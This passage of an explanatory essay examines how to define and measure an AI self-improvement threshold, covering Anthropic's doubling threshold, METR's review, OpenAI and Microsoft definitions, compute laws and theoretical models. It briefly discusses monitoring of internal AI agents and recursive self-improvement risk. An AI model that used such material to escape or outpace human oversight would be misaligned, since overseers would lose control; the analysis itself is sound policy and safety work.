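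Where the statistics did move in the predicted direction, they moved so slowly that Nordhaus put a singularity roughly a century or more away. The 2021 version reached the same conclusion, but its data predate the spread of large language models. The tests also cover the whole economy, so they could miss an acceleration confined to AI research. And a rise in capital's share of income can have other causes, such as weaker competition between companies.

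In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked for earlier signs in the AI industry and concluded it was too soon to tell. Claude Mythos Preview was about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but outside estimates put it on the existing trend on Epoch AI's version. Todd expected Mythos's 50% time horizon to be around 40 hours. METR later tested an early version of the model, but the result was too imprecise to settle the question.

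Todd also doubted the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. He preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times, a gain that would speed up overall progress by only about 20%.

The price of computing power is a less familiar indicator. If AI could do the work of a skilled employee, companies would pay far more for the chips to run it. Todd estimates that the rent for one high-end chip could rise from about $2 an hour towards $50. The price of computing power normally falls by about 30% a year, but it had just risen by 30% in four months. That rise might equally have been a brief one caused by the popularity of new coding tools.

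Revenue showed the clearest upward curve. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and when two companies grow at different steady rates, their combined growth rate always rises, even though neither is speeding up. For example, if one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. That total grows 3.6-fold, then 4.8-fold, then 6.7-fold, but it can never grow more than tenfold a year.

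## Numerical thresholds that companies, contracts and laws use

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve, with AI itself doing much of the work. In November 2026, the company said it had reached this threshold. Anthropic does not present the threshold as the start of the singularity, but it concerns the same process. Anthropic has also said what it plans to do on reaching it, so the case shows how such a threshold works in practice.

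### Anthropic's doubling

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the policy defines as making in one year the progress that "one would see in two years at baseline".

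The doubling comes with several conditions:

- Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so extra staff or computing power is not enough.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even more acceleration.
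- Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it.

The condition about further acceleration accounts for feedback, because a pace that doubles once and then levels off could come from a larger k in the growth equation, whatever the value of p.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold more than once. An earlier version used effective training compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one year meant growth of 35², or roughly a thousandfold. Version 3 of the policy referred instead to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 made clear that it meant overall progress.

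The two readings can give different answers for the same company at the same time. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation. Even if it is right, the pace of progress may not have doubled, because coding is only part of research and more labour brings diminishing returns. If the extra output acts like extra researchers and λ is 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much labour.

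### Comparing two slopes

Anthropic measures the pace with AECI, its own version of the index that Epoch AI fits to many benchmarks. An analyst plots the scores of Anthropic's best models against time, fits one straight line to the period before October 2025 and another to the period since, and divides the second slope by the first. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the invented example of an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, which means the pace has doubled.

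In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report of the model's test results, Anthropic put the earlier slope at about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Doubling that slope would mean about 27 points a year.

Dividing one slope by the other removes the arbitrary zero and unit of the index. But the ratio still depends on the spacing of the scores, which Lewis found to be the least reliable part of the scale, so a factor of 2 has a meaning only for a named index. For example, if METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, its slope in hours more than triples every year, although the doubling time stays the same.

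With so few models, a single one can also change the slope a lot. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace. Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the trend. It had no direct effect on the ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so did not advance the frontier. This is reasonable for a measure of the best available capability, but it means that an exceptionally good model raises the estimate at once and an ordinary later model does not lower it.

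### METR's assessment

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published their findings on 5 November. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on algorithms, training compute and headcount. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

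METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the scores rose 13.6 points a year before then, they have since risen about 26 a year, with an interval from about 20 to 38.

The estimate depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR attributes its higher figure to these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

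Drawing also on the other evidence, METR judges that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks. The earlier period already includes most of the faster growth that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration in addition to that one.

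Under the policy, the cause of the speed-up also matters. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with that guess. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

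The 80% matters because of how the policy defines its baseline. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.18 times the old one, and the actual pace is only 1.6 times that. The same data can therefore give 1.9 or 1.6, depending on whether the analyst compares Anthropic's present pace with its past pace or with what its present pace would be without AI. The first comparison needs only two slopes, but the second requires an estimate of the pace without AI.

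Informal Slack polls of staff provide much weaker evidence. Employees using the most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally.

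METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its sample size, the wording of its questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

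### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR submitted about a hundred pages, and the public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. It acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

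Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much".

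McCandlish's argument is plausible, and it would apply to any threshold based on how quickly AI improves itself. The best evidence about this feedback loop is a description of the methods that strengthened it, so a company that published everything needed to check its reported figure would also show its rivals how to reach it.

An outside reviewer with full access is the obvious compromise. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it access and let it use their models. Anthropic still chose the reviewer and controlled what the public could read, so the arrangement works only while the company is willing.

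Because so little evidence is public, the debate has focused on the AECI graph. Rodriguez reports Toby Ord's objection that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. If the analysis allows for a jump, the slope is only about 1.4 times the earlier one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the graph was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic had left unredacted.

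Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller in comparisons with other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him. METR repeated the calculation with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave a figure of around 2. The finding still depends on tasks that are easy to mark, which METR lists among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

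### The dispute over 1.97

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had become saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2".

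METR reviewed this part of the report with access to the unredacted text, and published the review on the same day as its larger assessment. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public description, "less than a factor of 2", was therefore true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration because a reader could take it to mean 1.3. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked to her as though Anthropic had crossed it.

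| Estimate | Speed-up | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | 1.4 | AECI, allowing for a single jump |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | AECI, without the newest internal models |
| METR, from AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Growth since October 2025 |
| METR, from the August report's private figures | 1.97 | Progress up to July |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) | Well-specified tasks, October 2026 |
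| Staff polls | about 12 | Individual productivity, by self-report |

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 0.03, while METR's confidence interval for AECI is 1.3 wide. At 13.6 points a year, that gap amounts to about 0.4 points, far less than one model can deviate from the trend. A measurement this imprecise could not show whether Anthropic was above or below 2.

A single cut-off, such as a factor of 2, does not specify how to treat uncertain results, so in practice whoever applies it decides the close cases, in this case Anthropic. The policy could have stated how much doubt is acceptable. For instance, it could treat the threshold as met once the upper end of the confidence interval reaches 2, so a result of 1.9 with an interval up to 2.8 would count. If the lower end had to reach 2, the same result would fall well short. The first rule gives more false alarms, while the second gives later warnings.

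### A threshold met by expectation

Five days after METR's publications, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it had relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had "observed from current models".

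One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card's statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic had a good reason to let expectations count. Benchmarks show the results of research done months earlier, so a company that waits for them will recognise an acceleration late. Anthropic warned in its first prospectus, of 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before.

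A forecast can give an earlier warning, but nobody outside the company can check it. Someone with the data can in principle recalculate an observed slope, as METR did, whereas a forecast depends on models that do not exist yet. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from describing the company's forecasts. The filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.

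The announcement's consequences are also less definite than the number. At the threshold, Anthropic plans to have what it calls "eyes on everything", recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

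Nine days later, on 19 November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq. Legal experts told NPR that shareholder pressure might now cloud safety decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes the main protection, a trust that can appoint four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Employees, including the founders, hold an estimated $232 billion in shares.

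Crossing the threshold brings costs and scrutiny, which gives a company a reason to report 1.97 as "less than 2". But a company whose AI doubles its research speed is attractive to investors, and leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The risk of lawsuits may have been a stronger reason than the safety policy for Anthropic to publish its determination, although the company has not explained why it chose to do so in the filing.

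### The share of research that Claude leads

Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) describes three further measures that Anthropic proposed in September 2026. The first is an index of how far AI has automated Anthropic's own research and development. Since August, Claude had led 26% of this work and taken some part in more than 90% of it.

The 26% covers only work that Claude "led", meaning work it carried through largely by itself, while the larger figure also includes work that people direct and Claude assists. Claude had led almost none of the research at the start of the year, according to Rodriguez, and people still supervised it in August. The index is therefore a much stricter measure than the share of merged code that Claude writes, which was already above 80% in May.

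Benjamin Todd has extrapolated the index and expects Claude to lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027. He considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast assumes the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over.

The index has no cut-off. Its 26% measures something different from the AI share of research labour at which growth turns upward, because Claude can do a task from start to finish that contributes little to the next model. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that assistance counts towards the 90%, not the 26%.

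A share can also rise because the total has changed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had come from giving Claude ten ideas to see what worked. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks of equal weight, of which Claude leads 26. If it then gives Claude another 48 small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, Claude leads 74 of 148 tasks. Its share rises from 26% to 50%, although people are doing as much as before. To prevent this, the index would have to weight tasks by their value to the research, but a company could then adjust the weights to get the result it wanted.

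Anthropic's other two measures concern control. One covers the monitoring of its internal agents, more than 30,000 of which were running at the same time. The monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. The other is the share of computing power for AI research and development that goes to safety, which was 6% in one week of July. Both measures address whether people can still supervise what is happening, the part of the singularity's definition that a speed-up leaves out, but neither measures the feedback loop.

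### OpenAI's factor of five

OpenAI set a much higher number. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with what OpenAI researchers could do in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other is that the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months.

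OpenAI gives four weeks as its example of a fifth of the time, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks per generation. At the speed-up METR measured at Anthropic, such a generation would take about ten and a half weeks. A company could therefore pass Anthropic's threshold and still be far below OpenAI's highest level. Neither company has shown that the nature of progress changes at a speed-up of 2 or 5. Each company's number reflects how early it wants a warning and what it intends to do in response. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is a strong reason to set the threshold high.

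The two definitions also have different weaknesses. Anthropic's depends on how an index is spaced. OpenAI's uses calendar time, which has a true zero, but somebody has to decide what counts as a generational improvement. If OpenAI released smaller updates more often, the time between versions would fall without any gain in speed. To prevent this, the framework requires equivalent progress, which again has to be measured. Requiring the pace to last several months keeps a single lucky model from meeting the threshold, but it also delays the warning. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring as much progress as 15 months did then.

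### A contract that defined AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI used a financial threshold rather than a benchmark score. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were not to extend to AGI, so the two companies needed to know when AGI had arrived. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between them defined AGI as a system that could generate the maximum profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

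Profit has some advantages over a capability index. It has a true zero and no upper limit, and accountants know how to audit it. But it is a poor proxy for intelligence. A useful but limited product might earn $100 billion over enough years, while a system that matched people at everything might earn little if competitors sold equivalent systems at cost. The test also concerned profits that a system was "capable" of generating, so auditing the accounts would not have shown whether it had been met.

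If AGI was declared, OpenAI stood to gain freedom and Microsoft stood to lose access, so each had a reason to check the other's claims. This was a strength of their definition that Anthropic's threshold lacks. The same conflict also made any judgement about AGI likely to lead to litigation.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, which made the panel's decision less important. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. A panel can consider evidence that a formula would leave out, but its members would have faced the same disagreements over the meaning of AGI that the formula was supposed to avoid.

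In April 2026 the companies removed this dependence as well. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. After trying a sum of money and a panel, two companies with expert legal advice and a lot at stake chose a date, which anyone can check.

### Training compute in law

Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also used 10²⁶.

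Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations multiplied by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text it trains on). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

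A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, and 10²⁶ operations is ten times as much computation as 10²⁵. Measurement error matters much less than it does for a slope, because a 10% error affects only models within about 10% of the threshold. An inspector could check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long.

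A compute threshold is a weak proxy for capability because better algorithms produce the same capability with fewer operations. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year. If efficiency triples annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that first required 10²⁶ operations would require about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. To keep covering models of the same capability, the law would have to cut its threshold by two-thirds every year.

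A limit on the final training run also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. These uses are the parts of the feedback loop most likely to grow as AI takes over research.

A developer can argue that a model above the European compute threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it as systemic risks. Compute therefore serves as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. An expert group advising California similarly called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" in a draft report quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. Dean Ball, a critic of an earlier Californian bill, praised the draft but disliked its treatment of compute thresholds.

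Legislators could also lower the threshold on a schedule that matches the rate at which algorithms improve. They would need a reliable estimate of that rate, and the most direct evidence is in companies' own records, such as the algorithmic efficiency data that Anthropic showed METR privately.

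## Whether the singularity has a threshold at all

The compute thresholds in European and Californian law differ by a factor of ten, and both can work because a model does not change in kind at either value. Drink-driving limits are similar. England allows drivers 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, while Scotland allows 50. A driver with 60 is equally impaired in both countries but breaks the law only in Scotland. The risk of a crash rises with each drink, and legislators picked a point that police can measure.

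An epidemic has a threshold that nobody chose and no government could change. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. *A statistical analysis of the novel coronavirus (COVID-19) in Italy and Spain* explains that the disease dies out if R₀ is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1, much like a nuclear chain reaction.

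Talk of the singularity usually implies a real threshold, one that exists regardless of where people draw lines. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Musk announced in February 2025 that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Altman wrote that June that "We are past the event horizon". An event horizon is a real threshold because it is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. A company that tightens its security when research doubles in speed needs only a conventional threshold, one that people choose.

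Real thresholds can still be hard to locate precisely. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, stress that R₀, the average number of people each case infects, depends on people's behaviour and surroundings as well as on the pathogen. Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007), in *Theory versus Data*, found that this average does not always mark the point at which epidemics begin. A threshold can therefore exist even when the number usually used for it is slightly wrong.

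### A reproduction number for AI research

The returns ratio is a candidate for a real threshold in AI, because the feedback speeds up only if it is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a model that resembles the study of epidemics. His reproduction number for AI research is

R = χa / σ

- a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if none of the benefit went to waste.
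- χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises.

With a = 3 and σ = 2, R is 0.75 if half of the benefit gets through (χ = 0.5), and gains fade over successive development cycles. If 80% gets through (χ = 0.8), R is 1.2 and gains compound. The AI models could be identical in both cases, since χ also depends on how fast a laboratory can review and test what its models produce.

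People might not notice when R passed 1. At best, each development cycle multiplies a gain by R, so with six-month cycles and an R of 1.05, a gain would take about seven years to double. As with the growth exponent, progress can also be very fast below the threshold, so a steep benchmark graph is weak evidence that R has passed 1.

R may also rise above 1 only temporarily. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, research capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. R starts at 0.75, passes 1 when capability reaches about 0.11, then falls back below 1 at about 0.30 because progress gets harder near the limit. The loop stops amplifying itself well before AGI, but superintelligence still arrives after about 25 years, compared with 96 years without feedback. In another scenario, R never reaches 1, and feedback still brings superintelligence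 forward by 22 years. These times are illustrative because nobody has measured a, χ or σ.

Companies could also cross the threshold together without any of them crossing it alone. If two laboratories' own loops each have an R of 0.6, and each laboratory also gains 0.6 from the other's advances, their combined R is 1.2, so improvements compound as they pass back and forth. Each laboratory could still truthfully report that its own loop was far below the threshold.

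*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the threshold is a certain capacity for self-reference. It argues that self-improvement compounds only in systems with this capacity and degenerates in others. If this is right, researchers would need a test for the capacity rather than a scale of intelligence.

### Objections to a real threshold

One objection is that the terms are too vague. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. This vagueness did little harm when AI was far from meeting any of the definitions, because everyone could see the general direction. By 2026 the best systems met some definitions and fell well short of others. Human intelligence is no more precise as a marker. Walsh describes it as a spread of abilities and asks whether a machine must surpass the average person or the cleverest one before runaway growth begins.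 He sees no reason for the human level to be a tipping point, though he allows that some other level might be.

A vague boundary still leaves clear cases. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are clearly bald and others are not. A pocket calculator has not brought about the singularity, and a machine that redesigned itself every hour and surpassed all human science would have. Clear cases are enough for discussing the distant future, but people want a threshold to settle the cases in between. A better reply is that a vague word can describe something that has a sharp boundary. "Epidemic" is vague because no particular number of cases makes an outbreak into one, but there is an exact threshold for whether an infection can spread through a population, an R₀ of 1.

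Another objection is that progress is continuous. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects weaker AI systems to transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive. He therefore predicts a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, shows how abrupt a slow takeoff could seem. In a version of its example, people produce 1 unit every year while AI output triples annually.

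| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 150% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and would double with a little growth in human output, so this barely counts as a slow takeoff. Yet economic growth rises from 2% to 100% in four years, even though AI output grows at a constant rate. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. It reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

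The table contains no real threshold, because its rules are the same every year. Burtsev's model has one, but growth near it is smooth. How sudden a change looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a threshold exists, and smooth progress does not rule one out.

AI's abilities are also uneven, so they may pass the human level years apart. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that gains on tasks a computer can check will carry over to other abilities. He describes a test in which AI agents tackled the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they failed to recognise when an approach was hopeless and start again.

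Because AI's abilities improve unevenly, AI won't pass people at everything on a single date, but this unevenness could still make its effect on research more abrupt. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that if nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Speeding up 99% of it raises that maximum to a hundred times. The last few abilities can therefore add more speed than all the earlier ones combined. Thorstad uses the point to argue that bottlenecks will slow AI down, which is right for as long as the bottlenecks last.

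The most damaging objection to a threshold based on capability level is that AI's effects depend on more than the system itself. *AGI is not a milestone* distinguishes capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people let it do. However capable an AI is, it cannot take over the work of a medical researcher if nobody allows it to run large trials on people. The essay contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose makers could see at once that it worked and whose effects were immediate. It predicts that AI will spread through the economy over decades, and concludes that no level of capability will have sudden effects.

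The same AI system could set off runaway growth in a laboratory with plenty of chips and fast testing, but not in one without them. If so, no score for the system alone could mark when runaway growth begins. A growth threshold could still exist, because Burtsev's R describes the AI together with the laboratory. Delamater and colleagues make the same point about R₀: a threshold can be real even though no property of the virus alone determines when an outbreak will cross it.

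### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that an intelligence explosion doesn't require intelligence to be a single measurable thing, which some critics doubt it is. He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more G can build systems with proportionately more still. H is any capacity people care about that always rises when G rises enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise with it, unless a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a possible G and a particular kind of reasoning as a possible H.

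Suppose people have a G of 100 and can build a system with a G of 110. That system has 10% more G than people, so it can build systems with at least 10% more G than those people can build, which means a G of 121 or more. After 49 generations, G is over a hundred times the human level. If H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, that rise in H takes 73 generations. Those generations could take weeks or centuries. The theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that G would reach infinity in finite time only if the generations became shorter quickly enough.

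The argument suggests a threshold at the point where a system can build another with more G than its own. Checking this requires only ranking the two systems by G, without scoring their intelligence. Chalmers adds that the first such system could in principle be far below the human level overall.

But passing this point does not guarantee an explosion. If the first generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, every system can build a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than people. Chalmers excludes this case by requiring proportionate gains, and proportions require a ratio scale. He concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as the logarithm, and he restricts it to measures that fit people's intuitions. He therefore avoids defining intelligence, but he still has to measure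 something. One option is the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks, on which Burtsev bases his measure. Money has a true zero, so costs can be compared as ratios.

Thorstad doubts that the gains would stay proportionate. Chalmers had supported the claim that they would with the example of Alan Turing, writing that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, so it is no evidence about the fortieth generation. He also objects that Chalmers shifts from discussing intelligence to discussing the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent machines.

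Thorstad argues more broadly that research tends to get harder. After adjusting for inflation, each billion dollars of research in the United States led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. These figures don't show that the growing difficulty outweighs the return to extra research labour, because a more capable AI, unlike a new drug, can do research itself.

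Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in results such as Elo ratings, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, so exponential progress looks linear on it. His argument about how long rapid growth must last is stronger. The singularity he criticises requires rapid growth to continue until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and crossing a growth threshold does not guarantee that. His objections therefore give more reason to doubt that history will be transformed than to doubt that a threshold exists.

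Hutter accepts most of Chalmers's argument but complains that it gives no account of intelligence, which leaves unclear what would explode. He imagines a society of AI systems in a simulated world with ever more computing power. If the extra power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra power instead creates more inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent. In both cases, the inhabitants would feel nothing unusual, but an outsider who measured G by the number of programs written per day would record an explosion.

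Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one. The answer hardly matters to anyone deciding how to respond, because a drug or a weapon that arrives decades early has the same effect whether its designer was cleverer than people or only faster. Hutter also expects that if the machine society expanded outwards, people would soon be competing with it for resources, and they would almost certainly notice that.

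### A limit that moves with the forecaster

If the singularity is a limit on prediction, its threshold depends on who is predicting. An engineer at an AI company who works with unreleased models might foresee developments two years ahead, while an outsider might foresee them only six months ahead. The outsider would then reach the limit first, although both live in the same world with the same AI.

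The limit also moves as forecasters improve. If AI progress doubles in speed, the engineer's two years may shrink to one. If better forecasting tools, which may themselves be AI, later let the engineer predict twice as far ahead, the limit returns to two years. A capability score would rise throughout, so no one could use it to locate the limit.

The limits of prediction also depend on the question. Hutter thinks that people who could no longer follow the affairs of a machine society might still monitor its coarse statistical and thermodynamic properties. He also expects its members to compete for computing resources, whatever their original goals. A threshold for unpredictability would therefore have to specify the forecasters, their tools, the questions and the required accuracy. People could agree on all four, but the threshold would then be a convention.

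Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. An exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. If capability doubles every year, each year adds as much as all the previous years together, so people in any year could believe they were at the critical point.

This is a good reason to distrust the look of a graph, but a weaker reason to give up on measurement. Doubling times stay constant along an exponential curve, so a fall in them would be a real change that people could detect at the time. Burtsev thinks a change in R might become detectable before the most visible acceleration. Rosman was less hopeful, telling TechCentral that people are unlikely to recognise a clear threshold when it arrives. Both could be right if only the companies can make the measurements.

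### Alternatives to a single number

A range would suit a gradual change better than a single value. A company could begin extra monitoring when AI research reaches 1.5 times its old pace and stop training at 2.5 times, instead of acting when the pace doubles. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would then matter much less, since both are well inside the range. The company would give up a single date for the singularity, and it would still have to defend two cut-offs. Close cases would arise at both, though they would matter less at the lower one if crossing it only led to more monitoring.

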